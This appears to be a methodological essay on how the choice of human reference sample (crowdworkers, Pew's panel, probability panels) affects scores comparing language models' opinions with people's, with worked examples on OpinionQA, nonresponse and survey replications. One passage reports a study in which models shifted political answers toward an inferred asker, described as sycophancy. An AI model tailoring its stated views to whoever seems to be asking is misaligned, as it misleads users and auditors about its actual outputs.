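Model A agrees perfectly with the careful participants, but its average error against the whole sample is 0.45 points. Model B is too cautious by the same amount, yet it appears to match the whole sample perfectly. Random answers can therefore make a model with firm verdicts appear to agree less with participants than it does, and a model that stays near the middle appear to agree more.

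The correlation is 1 for both models against both sets of averages, so it does not reveal the problem. In a real study it would fall a little, because random answers also add noise. If six of an item's 30 raters answer at random, they typically move its mean up or down by about 0.2 points. This noise barely changes the correlation on a list that runs from atrocities to rescues, but on a list of similar wrongs, where the careful raters' averages have a standard deviation of only 0.6, it alone would reduce a perfect model's correlation to about .92.

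Random answers in the human sample would also make models' ratings look more extreme than people's, as Grizzard found. But random answers are unlikely to explain all such gaps. In the rewording study, GPT-4o-mini rated the original beard scenario almost a point more harshly than people did. To produce that gap alone, about a quarter of the participants would have had to answer at random, and the researchers had already removed those who failed an attention check.

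On a question with two options, random answers bring each share closer to 50%. They cannot be expected to reverse a majority, however many people give them, whereas enough people saying yes to everything could. Random answers distort lopsided opinions most and evenly divided ones hardly at all, so whether a careful sample or a representative one is better depends on the question.

Suppose 30% of the public accepts some contested act. The estimate from a careful but liberal crowd might be 42%, while the estimate from a representative sample in which a tenth of people answer at random would be 32%. For a view that only 3% of the public holds, the estimates might be 4% from the crowd and 7.7% from the representative sample. In this example, the representative sample is the better reference for the contested act, and the crowd is better for the rare view.

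## OpinionQA and the errors of Pew's American Trends Panel

In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues turned surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel into OpinionQA, a set of questions for comparing language models with the American public. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes it as a popular dataset. Its human answers come from a probability panel rather than crowdworkers, and it has separate results for liberals, conservatives and dozens of other groups. Readers can therefore use it to estimate how much a model's score would change if the model were compared with crowdworkers whose politics were unusual.

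### How Pew's surveys became a test of models

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021. Each survey had about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents. They rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one, so that each could stand alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on a previous answer. They used Pew's weights to calculate how the whole public had answered each question, and did the same for 60 groups defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and ideology.

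The researchers gave the models each question with lettered answers and no description of who should be answering. A language model assigns a probability to every next piece of text, so the researchers looked up the probabilities of the letters, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. If a model gave A a probability of 30%, B 10% and other text 60%, its opinion would count as 75% A and 25% B. The opinion alignment score then measured how close these rescaled probabilities were to the distribution of human answers.

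Many of the questions have little to do with morality. Seventy-three are about guns and only four are about abortion. Some are about the respondent's household rather than opinions, such as how many guns in the home are kept loaded or how far the respondent trusts a spouse with money. A model has no home or spouse, so its answers to these are poor evidence about its values. A high overall score mostly indicates agreement on American public affairs, so a researcher interested in moral judgment would do better to select the relevant questions.

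### Further from everyone, but less so from liberals

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to continue text from the internet. The companies had trained the other five further on human feedback, meaning answers that people had written or rated. All nine were further from the public as a whole than the least typical of the 60 groups was. Most were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

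The base models were closest to moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. AI21's feedback-trained model resembled the base models, so feedback training does not always have this effect. The table gives scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and for two of its feedback-trained models, text-ada-001 and text-davinci-003.

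| Group | davinci | text-ada-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.702 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.696 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.688 | 0.711 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.710 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.695 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.709 | 0.692 |
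| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 0.795 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.704 | 0.698 |

For every group in the table, including liberals, text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci. Its score was 0.053 lower for liberals and 0.111 lower for the very conservative, so it moved away from both groups, but further from the very conservative. This result is commonly but wrongly summarised as human feedback moving the models towards liberals.

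Part of the general drop occurred because text-davinci-003 gave one answer a probability above 99% on most questions, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. If 60% of a group approves of something, a model that always answers "approve" scores 0.60, while a model that splits its probability evenly between approval and disapproval scores 0.90. The formula therefore gives higher scores to models that spread their probability across the answers to questions that divide people. This may be one reason why ada, the smallest base model, had the highest scores.

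Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with each group's most common answer, to separate how certain a model's answers were from which way they leaned politically. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which few real groups of Democrats would match. But its answers on religion were closer to those of conservatives.

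The groups that the OpenAI models matched best resemble the workers OpenAI described in its paper on InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Those workers were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or over. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this resemblance does not show why the models match those groups, because OpenAI has not published who labelled the data for its commercial models.

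The results for age give another reason for caution. Santurkar and colleagues list people over 65 among the groups that all the models represented poorly. A shortage of older labellers can't explain the age gap in davinci, which was trained without human feedback and scored 0.025 lower for people over 65 than for people under 30. That gap probably reflects who writes on the internet. Text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback, was about equally far from both groups, with a difference of only 0.002.

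### What a left-leaning crowd would do to the score

The table also shows how much the reference sample's politics could matter. The score differs by 0.060 between the best- and worst-matched ideological groups for text-davinci-003, but by only 0.024 for davinci, which matches moderates best.

No researcher is likely to replace a sample of very conservative people with a sample of liberals, so the effect of a realistic imbalance should be much smaller. Suppose the public is 25% liberal, 35% moderate and 40% conservative, and a crowd is 50% liberal, 30% moderate and 20% conservative. Averaging the group scores in these proportions gives:

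| Model | Public | Left-leaning crowd |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.700 | 0.709 |

Using the crowdworker sample as the reference improves text-davinci-003's score by just under 0.01 and leaves davinci's almost unchanged. A left-leaning reference sample therefore improves the scores of models that lean the same way, but only slightly when the questions cover as many subjects as OpinionQA does. The large gap between davinci and the other two models would still be visible. The order of text-ada-001 and text-davinci-003 does reverse, but their scores are so close that ranking them means little.

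These averages are estimates, because a model can score higher with a mixed sample than it does on average with the groups in it. If a model approves of an act half the time, while 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives approve, it scores 0.70 with each group. It scores 1 with an equal mixture of the two, since half of the mixture approves.

The distance between the two samples sets a firmer limit on how much a model's score can change. If a quarter of a sample changes from Republicans to Democrats, its answers move by a quarter of the distance between the parties. On climate change, the parties were about as far apart as most models were from the public, roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so even an imbalance this large could change a model's score by only about 0.05 to 0.075. The limit is lower on subjects where the parties agree more.

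Effects are likely to be larger than the table shows when researchers choose divisive questions. Santurkar and colleagues used 500 questions on which groups often disagreed to test whether models could imitate particular groups, and *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* describes OpinionQA as consisting of 500 such questions. A score on the contentious questions is a different measurement from a score on all 1,498, though both may be called OpinionQA.

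The calculation also assumes that liberals in the crowd hold the same views as liberals on Pew's panel. Clifford and colleagues found that liberals on MTurk held more characteristically liberal views than liberals in national samples. Some opt-in samples also contain many careless or dishonest answers. In Pew's 2021 accuracy test, even after weighting by party, the opt-in samples had errors on two-option questions large enough to change a score by about 0.07. Political imbalance is therefore probably a small part of the difference between a crowd and a panel.

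OpinionQA has no crowdworker answers, so it can't measure the whole difference between crowdworker and representative samples. To measure it, researchers could ask Prolific or Connect participants the questions from a new Pew survey in the same week that Pew runs it, then score one model's answers against both samples. They could also compare the two samples before testing a model, since the distance between them would limit how much any model's score could change from one sample to the other.

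### Results for newer models

The models in the 2023 study are now several generations old. Later studies have used similar measures but asked different questions in different ways, so their scores do not form a trend. For example, GPT-5 averaged 0.86 across countries in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, the highest of the models tested. That is well above text-davinci-003's 0.70, but the two scores are based on different people and different questions.

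*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on the 30 most partisan questions from Pew's panel. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers leaned modestly to the left. When the asker was first introduced as an ordinary American answering a survey, the answers were 0.035 further from those of Democrats. An introduction from a retiree had nearly the same effect. When asked which answer a person who gave no introduction would prefer, the models picked one associated with Democrats 75% of the time.

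The study argues that such tests partly measure how models adapt to the person who seems to be asking. If so, a model has no single political position for a survey to measure. The shift of 0.035 is larger than the change of about 0.01 that a left-leaning crowd would probably cause in text-davinci-003's score, although the 30 questions were chosen to divide the parties.

How the researcher obtains the answers can matter even more. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to predict answers to 84 political questions. In the first, the model answered each question 20 times while playing a member of a demographic group. In the second, it directly estimated the share of the group that would choose each option.

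The human answers came from about 60,000 participants in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. Direct estimates were closer to these answers than role-played answers were in 77% of cases, and their average distance was 0.107 lower. The role-played answers were far too uniform, while the direct estimates had almost the right spread.

That difference of 0.107 is nearly twice the difference of 0.060 between text-davinci-003's best and worst ideological groups. The comparison is rough because the surveys and models differ, but it suggests that changing the prompt can have a larger effect than changing the reference sample. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's training data might have included summaries of the survey's results. The same could be true of newer models tested on OpinionQA, since its surveys are at least five years old.

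Current models are fairly good at predicting what people think, which is a different task from giving an opinion. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimated how groups of Europeans had answered recent opinion surveys. They correctly estimated whether a group was above or below the national figure about 79% to 83% of the time, counting an estimate equal to the national figure as half right. A model that can predict conservatives' views this well may still give liberal answers when asked for its own, so accurate prediction is not evidence that a model's default answers are representative of the population.

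Models' answers also still vary too little. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models' answers varied less than people's, especially when the models were trained to follow instructions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which uses Pew's panel for its human answers, argues that base models are better suited to simulating opinions by generating text. This fits the 2023 result, in which base models' answers were closer to the public's than those of most models trained on human feedback.

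### Nonresponse on the panel

These studies treat the panel's answers as the public's. But only about 3% of the people Pew approaches at random end up answering a given survey, and they may differ from everyone else.

Pew Research Center recruited panel members through random telephone calls until 2018, when it switched to postal addresses. Everyone who answered the three OpinionQA surveys from 2017 had therefore joined by telephone. The 2021 accuracy test took place after Pew had changed its recruitment and weighting, so the test's good results may not apply to the earlier surveys.

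A low response rate does not by itself make a survey wrong. For a simple percentage, before any weighting, the error is:

nonresponse bias = share who did not respond × (respondents' figure − nonrespondents' figure)

The bias from nonresponse is the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. If 50% of respondents and 45% of nonrespondents approve of an act, a survey with a 3% response rate overstates approval by 0.97 × 5, or about 4.9 points. With a 40% response rate and the same difference, it still overstates approval by 3 points. If both groups approve at the same rate, neither survey is biased.

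This problem can occur even when the response rate is high. About 40% of the people selected for the 2020 American National Election Study (ANES) took part, yet the study overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump. Tyler, Hillygus and colleagues (2026) investigated the error in *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares*, using voter records, interviews from 2016 and a follow-up survey of nonrespondents. They considered whether the study had missed some people altogether, whether participants had skipped questions or misreported their votes, and whether Trump's supporters had been less willing to take part.

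Trump's supporters were less likely to respond, and those who did were less likely to finish the survey. Tyler and colleagues estimate that this difference was large enough to account for the whole error. They call the nonresponse nonignorable, meaning that willingness to respond depended on political preference itself and not only on characteristics such as age or education that weighting could correct for.

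This finding also affects research on crowdworkers. Stagnaro and colleagues used the 2020 ANES as their population benchmark when they compared nine opt-in sources. If that survey included too few Trump supporters, some left-leaning crowd samples may have looked closer to the public than they were.

Enns and Marshall, whose company sells both kinds of sample, use the ANES result to argue that random selection no longer guarantees a representative sample. They also cite an expensive probability survey from October 2020 that put Biden nearly 21 points ahead, overstating his lead by more than 16 points. They then use an invented example about the duty to vote to explain how weighting can make nonresponse bias worse.

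| | Share of the country | Share of the sample | Believe in a duty to vote, country | Believe in a duty to vote, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

In the country, 48% of people believe in the duty. The unweighted sample gives 64%, because the non-graduates who agreed to answer are unusually civic-minded. Weighting by education gives these non-graduates more influence and raises the estimate to 66%.

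SSRS, a survey company that does Pew's fieldwork and runs its own probability panel, found less reason for concern in 2024. It tracked which of its panel members answered its surveys that year, among those who had already said whom they would vote for. After adjusting for demographics, it found that Trump's supporters were about as likely to respond as other members, whether or not it also adjusted for party. Its last estimate before the election was close to the result. But the analysis covers only people who had agreed to join the panel, so, as SSRS acknowledges, it could not have detected a difference between them and those who refused. Pew loses far more people at recruitment than in any later survey, so the analysis leaves out the stage where bias is most likely.

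### Too many voters

The clearest known fault in probability panels is that they contain too many politically active people. They overstated turnout by 8 or 9 points in the 2021 test, and the error remained even after Pew Research Center weighted by volunteering and voter registration.

The effect of having too many voters in a sample depends on how much voters and nonvoters disagree on the moral question being asked. If the share of voters is 8 percentage points too high, and 60% of voters but only 40% of nonvoters approve of an act, the estimated approval is too high by 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 points. That could change a model's score on the question by 0.016. The effect would be larger on questions about civic duty, where the two groups probably differ more, and close to zero on most private moral questions.

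Pew Research Center now weights its panel to the official vote shares from 2024 and to a University of Florida estimate of turnout. It counts members as voters only if a national voter registry confirms that they voted. These changes should correct the number of voters in new surveys, but they don't correct the surveys in OpinionQA. They also can't ensure that the nonvoters on the panel resemble other nonvoters, who are less likely to join a survey panel.

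Pew's weighting targets for party and religion come from a separate yearly survey, which people can answer on paper, online or by telephone. In 2026 it had 5,511 respondents and a response rate of 30%, according to SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* (2026). That is ten times the panel's rate, but the ANES had an even higher response rate and still underrepresented Trump supporters. If Republicans were also less willing to answer the reference survey, weighting the panel to its results would reproduce the error.

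### Long-serving members

Years of answering surveys might also change panelists' opinions or how they report them, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. By October 2020, members who had joined Pew's panel in 2014 had completed 58 surveys on average.

Amaya, Hatley and Lau (2021), in *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, tested for Pew whether repeated surveys change members' answers. After a survey about news in November 2019, they left 1,000 randomly chosen members out of further surveys on the subject and invited the other 10,855 to six more. In August 2020 both groups answered some of the original questions again. Among those left out, 57% said they followed government affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those surveyed repeatedly. If surveys made people more interested in politics, the second figure should have been higher than the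 first.

Amaya and colleagues think that members become more honest as they come to trust Pew and feel less need to exaggerate how well informed they are. They admit that tired or hurried members could produce the same pattern. Party identification hardly changed, with no significant difference in 20 comparisons between people who joined in different years. Joining did seem to make people slightly more likely to register to vote.

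Pew has an interest in finding its panel sound, but it chose the questions it considered most likely to reveal a problem. A difference of 7 points could change a score by 0.07 on a question with two options, so conditioning could matter for questions about people's own habits. The study included no questions about whether particular acts were right or wrong. Answering questionnaires probably changes opinions about abortion or euthanasia less easily than it changes reports of how often someone reads the news.

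Many people also leave the panel. Pew Research Center deliberately retires some members from overrepresented groups. Other departures could further bias the panel, since people who stay for years may be more patient or more interested in public affairs than those who drop out.

### Sensitive questions, wording and old surveys

Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that Pew's panel has had problems with social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Answers to moral questions are prone to this bias. If people condemn lying in a survey but excuse it in private, a model that condemns lying will match their survey answers but not their beliefs. Crowdworkers also want to make a good impression, so surveying them instead would not solve the problem.

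*Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) is the largest summary of panel errors. It collects 1,897 estimates from 44 studies in 12 countries and compares each with official statistics or a survey that used traditional methods. The average relative bias was 23% and the median 12%.

Relative bias is the error divided by the true figure, so these percentages are not percentage points. If 1% of people have tried a drug and a panel reports 2%, the relative bias is 100%, although the error is only one point. If 50% hold an opinion and the panel reports 55%, the relative bias is only 10%, although the error is five points. A few rare behaviours can therefore greatly raise the average relative bias, and the 23% does not translate directly into a change in a model's score.

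Relative bias averaged 42% for questions on highly sensitive subjects such as crime, sexuality, religion and drug use, and 22% for questions with no sensitive content. Some of that gap may arise because sensitive behaviours are often rare. Relative bias averaged 15% for questions with ordered answers, the usual format for moral opinions, and 30% for those with unordered categories.

About 94% of the variation in accuracy that Ivanovska and colleagues found was between questions in the same study, and only 6% was between studies. A question's broad topic, such as health or politics, made no significant difference. The analysis shows that probability panels have substantial errors, but it included no opt-in samples, so it doesn't show that the panels have lost their advantage over them.

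Wording can make people and models disagree even when the sample is perfect. Pew's respondents answered each question as part of a questionnaire, where earlier questions can influence later answers, while the models received each question on its own. Scores also depend on how the answer options are treated. When the last option is neutral, such as "neither good nor bad", Santurkar and colleagues place it at the midpoint of the others, although some people may choose it because they have no opinion.

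The surveys are also getting old. One includes a question about whether restrictions during the coronavirus outbreak should have been stricter, and another, from 2017, includes questions about computer programs that make hiring decisions. If Americans have changed their minds since then, a 2026 model that matches today's public will lose points because its answers differ from the older ones. Pew still runs new surveys, so researchers could test current models against recent answers.

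### Errors large enough to change a conclusion

The table below shows how much several of these errors could change a model's score on a two-option question. The average errors come from factual questions in Pew's 2021 test, and errors on moral questions may be larger or smaller.

| Source of error | Error in percentage points | Possible change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, all adults in Pew's August 2026 survey | 1.6 | 0.016 |
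| Chance, adults born in 2001 or later in that survey | 7.5 | 0.075 |
| 8 points too many voters, who differ from nonvoters by 20 points | 1.6 | 0.016 |
| Average error, probability panels | 3.3 | 0.033 |
| Average error, opt-in samples | 7.1 | 0.071 |

When two models are compared with the same sample, an error in the sample may affect both scores equally. Suppose 50% of a sample approves of an act, and two models approve 70% and 80% of the time. They score 0.80 and 0.70. If the true share is 53%, both should score 0.03 higher, and the gap between them is still 0.10. But if the models approve 40% and 60% of the time, both score 0.90 against the sample, but their true scores are 0.87 and 0.93. An error in the sample can therefore change the gap between two models' scores by up to twice the size of the error.

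Even in this worst case, the usual errors of a probability panel would not reverse the main comparison in OpinionQA. Against the whole public, davinci scored about 0.79 and text-davinci-003 about 0.70. An average error of 0.033 could change that gap of 0.09 by at most 0.066. An opt-in sample with an average error of 0.071 could change it by up to 0.142, enough to reverse the order. Errors that large would rarely all favour the same model, but using a panel makes davinci's higher score much harder to attribute to errors in the sample.

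The scores of text-ada-001 and text-davinci-003 against the whole public were less than 0.01 apart, so almost any of the errors in the table could put either one ahead. Such errors could also reverse a finding that a model matches young adults slightly better than older ones, if that finding depends on a few questions. Pew's August 2026 survey had only 252 respondents born in 2001 or later.

The finding that text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals than to conservatives probably also holds, although the gap of 0.038 is not much larger than the panels' average error. Evidence on nonresponse suggests that the true gap may be wider. If conservatives who refuse surveys distrust institutions more, or support Trump more firmly, than those who answer, the model is probably even further from conservatives as a whole than its score indicates.

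## Twenty-seven survey experiments repeated with convenience samples

The errors examined so far concern levels, meaning how many people hold an opinion or how strongly they hold it. Psychologists who study morality are often more interested in effects. They show one group a scenario and another group the same scenario with one change, and the effect is the difference between the groups' answers. A sample can give a wrong estimate of how many people approve of an act and still give a correct estimate of how much approval falls when researchers change a detail.

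Political scientists have used Mechanical Turk to repeat experiments first run on national samples, and the effects usually matched well. There is less evidence for moral scenarios, but it suggests that crowdworkers are a better guide to what influences people's judgments than to how many people approve.

### Why a skewed sample can measure an effect correctly

Suppose researchers ask whether it is acceptable to cause one death to save five people. The death is a side effect of the rescue in one version and the means of rescue in the other, as when someone pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it. In this invented example, 40% of religious people and 60% of nonreligious people accept causing the death as a side effect, while 20% of religious people and 40% of nonreligious people accept causing it as a means. The country is 70% religious, but a crowdworker sample is only 30% religious.

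| | Country | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the death as a side effect | 46% | 54% |
| Accept the death as a means | 26% | 34% |
| Effect of the change | 20 points | 20 points |

The crowdworker sample overstates acceptance by 8 points in both versions and gives the side-effect version the wrong majority label. It still measures the effect correctly, because acceptance falls by 20 points among religious and nonreligious people alike.

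The result is different if religious people react less to the change. If their acceptance falls only from 40% to 35%, the effect is 9.5 points in the country and 15.5 points among the crowdworkers. With two groups, the error is:

error in the effect = error in one group's share × difference between the groups' effects

Here that is 0.4 × 15, or 6 points. A more general formula covers any number of groups:

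error in the effect = r × (standard deviation of chances of inclusion) × (standard deviation of effects)

A person with a chance of inclusion of 1 is as likely as the average person to be in the sample, and r is the correlation between people's chances of inclusion and the size of their reactions. In the example, r is 1 and the standard deviations are about 0.87 and 6.9 points, so the error is again 6 points. If everyone reacts alike, the last term is zero and even a badly skewed sample causes no error. The error is also zero if reactions vary but are unrelated to who takes part.

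Weighting by religion would correct the 6-point error if religious crowdworkers react like other religious people. It can't help when reactions depend on something nobody measured. Coppock (2019), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, constructs an example in which the true average effect is 0.50 but the convenience sample's estimate is −0.57.

### How closely the effects matched

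*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) compares 27 experiments that researchers first ran on nationally representative samples and then repeated on MTurk with the same materials. Most of the original participants belonged to a probability panel run by the survey company GfK. The two sets of experiments contain 101,745 responses on subjects such as foreign trade, the death penalty and attitudes to people with mental illness.

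Coppock had earlier compared average effects in 12 experiments, 11 of which are among the 27. Across 40 effects, the results from the original samples correlated at .85 with those from MTurk. He also repeated three of the 12 experiments on a new national sample. Across their ten effects, the original results correlated at .90 with the MTurk results and at .85 with the new national results. In these three experiments, MTurk reproduced the original results about as well as a second national sample did, though ten effects are too few to distinguish .85 from .90.

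A correlation would also be high if every effect were twice as large on MTurk. Coppock and his co-authors therefore fitted lines to the effects, using a method that allows for chance error in both samples. A slope of 1 means that differences between experiments were equally large in the two samples. They divided participants into 16 groups by age, education, sex, race, ideology and party, and calculated each experiment's effect within each group.

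| Group | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.71 | 0.37 to 1.05 |
| Moderate | 1.01 | 0.49 to 1.53 |
| Conservative | 0.75 | 0.52 to 0.99 |
| Aged 18 to 39 | 0.82 | 0.51 to 1.12 |
| Aged 60 or over | 0.95 | 0.61 to 1.29 |
| No college degree | 0.93 | 0.61 to 1.25 |
| Graduate school | 0.72 | 0.28 to 1.15 |

The slopes range from 0.71 to 1.01, and only the interval for conservatives excludes 1. However, 15 of the 16 slopes are below 1, so effects tended to be somewhat larger on MTurk than in the national samples. This pattern is only suggestive, because each participant belongs to several groups and the slopes are therefore not independent, but it is still a reason not to treat the size of an MTurk effect as exact.

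Across all the groups and experiments, Coppock and colleagues compared 393 pairs of effects. The two effects differed significantly in 59 pairs (15%). Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, so some of the 59 are probably real. No pair had significant effects in opposite directions.

### Do people react alike?

The close match could mean that people of all kinds react in much the same way, or that reactions vary in ways unrelated to who joined MTurk. To decide between these explanations, Coppock and colleagues compared how different groups of people reacted within each experiment. If a message really persuades older people more than younger people, for example, the difference should appear in both samples.

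The effects for each group were so close to the experiment's average that the remaining differences looked mostly like noise. A group with a large effect in one sample often had an unremarkable one in the other. In a joint test, the pattern of group effects differed significantly between the two samples in only two of the 27 experiments. The researchers conclude that the samples match mainly because effects differ little between kinds of people.

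This is a reasonable conclusion for differences large enough to reverse a result, but the tests could easily have missed smaller ones. In a simulation, Coppock estimated that a test with 500 people per version has about an 80% chance of detecting effects that vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. The messages in his 12 experiments typically moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, so the test could miss variation nearly as large as the effect itself.

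The comparison of groups was also coarse, because it combined all nonwhite participants into one group and left out religion, which is more likely to matter for moral questions than for questions about foreign trade.

The match is weaker when researchers have reason to expect group differences. Coppock cites an earlier study of such cases, in which effects on MTurk correlated at only .41 with effects in a YouGov sample. Stagnaro and colleagues also found some group differences only in their more representative sources.

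### People who first refused to join a panel

MTurk workers and members of probability panels have all agreed to answer surveys, so their reactions could match each other but differ from those of people who refuse. In 2024, researchers tested this using 50 experiments run between 2017 and 2020 on AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability panel.

NORC recruits AmeriSpeak members in two stages. It first sends letters, makes telephone calls and offers a modest payment, and about 6% of the people it approaches join. It then selects some of the others at random, offers them more money and usually sends an interviewer to their homes. About 28% of these people join. NORC gave the researchers records of who had joined at each stage, so they could compare eager members with reluctant ones. Reluctant members made up 38% of the participants. Of these, 33% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 40% of eager members,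 and earlier research had found reluctant members somewhat more conservative.

The effects were nearly the same for eager and reluctant members. The slope between the two groups' effects was 1.05, with a standard error of 0.07. The groups reacted significantly differently in four of the 50 experiments, and chance alone would produce two or three. Reluctance to answer surveys therefore seems to have little to do with how people react to experiments like these, even though it is associated with some differences in background and politics.

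The study could not include the roughly 72% who still refused after the second approach. The results apply to them too if they react as reluctant members do, but no data from the panel can confirm that they do.

### Students, MTurk workers and a broader sample

The economists Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, compared levels and relationships directly by giving students, MTurk workers and a broader American sample the same paid tasks, which measured behaviour such as taking risks, lying, and sharing money with a stranger. According to the American Economic Association's *Beyond the lab* (2021), the students included about 90% of undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The broader sample of 1,000 people came from Survey Sampling International, a commercial supplier of online participants, so it was probably an opt-in sample. It was still much more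 varied than the MTurk sample. For example, 13% of its members were 65 or over, compared with 1% of the MTurk workers.

Average behavior differed considerably between samples. In one task, participants could invest any part of 100 tokens in a risky project. Snowberg and Yariv's *Online Appendix for "Testing the Waters"* shows that the students invested 59 tokens on average and the MTurk workers 44. Weighting the students by sex lowered their average only to 57, and weighting them by race raised it to 64. Neither result is close to the MTurk average, which suggests that sex and race explain little of the difference.

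Relationships between behaviours were more alike across the samples. The appendix classifies 55 correlations in each sample as positive, negative or not significant at the 5% level. The classification was the same in all three samples for 25 of the 55, and most of the others were significant in one sample but not in another. Only two correlations were significantly positive in one sample and significantly negative in another. For example, participants who did better on reasoning tests were less confident in their guesses in the MTurk and broader samples, but more confident in the Caltech sample.

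The three populations agreed completely on fewer than half of the 55 correlations, but even samples from a single pool disagree by chance. When Snowberg and Yariv repeatedly divided MTurk workers into three random groups, the groups agreed on about 37 of the correlations. They used a looser 10% significance level for that comparison, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the three populations differed somewhat more than chance would explain. Noise may be part of the reason, because it can hide a real correlation and Snowberg and Yariv found more of it in the non-student samples.

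Whether the differences matter depends on the researcher's aim. Snowberg told the AEA that students are adequate if a policy depends only on people valuing money now more than money later. Students are a poor guide if the policy depends on how strong that preference is, because they discount the future less than other people do.

### Trolley problems, age and country

Three of the 27 repeated experiments concern topics close to moral judgment: the death penalty, harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, and whether people facing foreclosure deserve help. Coppock and colleagues did not find a significantly different pattern of group effects on MTurk in any of the three. But these experiments are about public policy, and none of the 27 is about a trolley problem or the difference between harming someone and letting harm happen.

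For moral scenarios, most of the available evidence comes from comparing different kinds of people rather than from repeating an experiment on a probability sample, and much of it is reassuring. The review *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* describes a study of mainly Western participants aged 10 to 87. They judged harm as worse when it resulted from action rather than inaction, when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it involved physical contact. None of these effects differed significantly with age. A sample with too few older people might therefore still measure these effects well, although a study with few very old participants could miss a difference among them.

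The same review reports that in another study age explained only 1.4% of the variation in judgments of trolley problems, a correlation of about .12. That result concerns the level of people's judgments, so older and younger people could still react quite differently to a change in the scenario.

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe reaches a similar conclusion about philosophical cases more generally, although early studies had seemed to show that people's intuitions depended on their background.

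One exception is *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, in which participants decided, alone or in a group, whether to act in a trolley problem.

| | Chose to act alone | Chose to act in a group | Effect of deciding in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 77.4% | 84.6% | +7.2 points |
| Adults | 45.5% | 35.5% | −10.0 points |

The two age groups' responses differed in level, and deciding in a group shifted them in opposite directions. Researchers who tested only adolescents would have been wrong about adults on both counts. Each cell of the table contains fewer than 100 people, and the difference between the two effects was only moderately significant (p = .028), so the finding needs repeating. The experiment also varied how people reached a decision, not the scenario itself.

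Another reason for caution is that moral effects can be much larger than the political effects that Coppock studied. According to *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of trolley problems in Nicaragua, about four fifths of participants in earlier research approved of pulling a lever to divert the trolley, but only about half approved of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it. That 30-point difference is roughly 0.6 to 0.75 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for a typical political message. A large average effect leaves much more room for differences between people than a small one, which leaves little unless some people react in the opposite direction.

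In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychological findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Effects varied significantly between samples for 11 of the findings, most of which were among those with the largest effects. Only one effect varied by more than the researchers considered slight. Whether participants took part online or in a laboratory made very little difference.

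A group's starting level can also limit the size of an effect. If only 10% of a group would ever accept a killing, no change to the scenario can lower acceptance by 30 points. Groups that start from very different levels may therefore show different effects, even if the same considerations matter to all of them.

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but its strength varied substantially. A crowdworker sample is therefore more likely to show the right direction of a moral effect than its exact size, especially when researchers apply the result to other countries.

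### Approval and reactions in MoCa

The distinction also affects how researchers compare models with people. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made both kinds of comparison on the same data. They took 62 moral stories from four psychology papers and asked 25 people on a crowdsourcing platform whether the action in each story was morally permissible. Experts recorded the factors present in each story, such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The study also includes 144 stories about what caused an event.

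The comparison of levels classified each moral story as a "yes" if more than 60% of people found the action permissible, a "no" if fewer than 40% did, and ambiguous otherwise. GPT-4 had the highest agreement with these categories, at 42%. A model that called every story ambiguous would have done better, matching 29 of the 62, or 47%.

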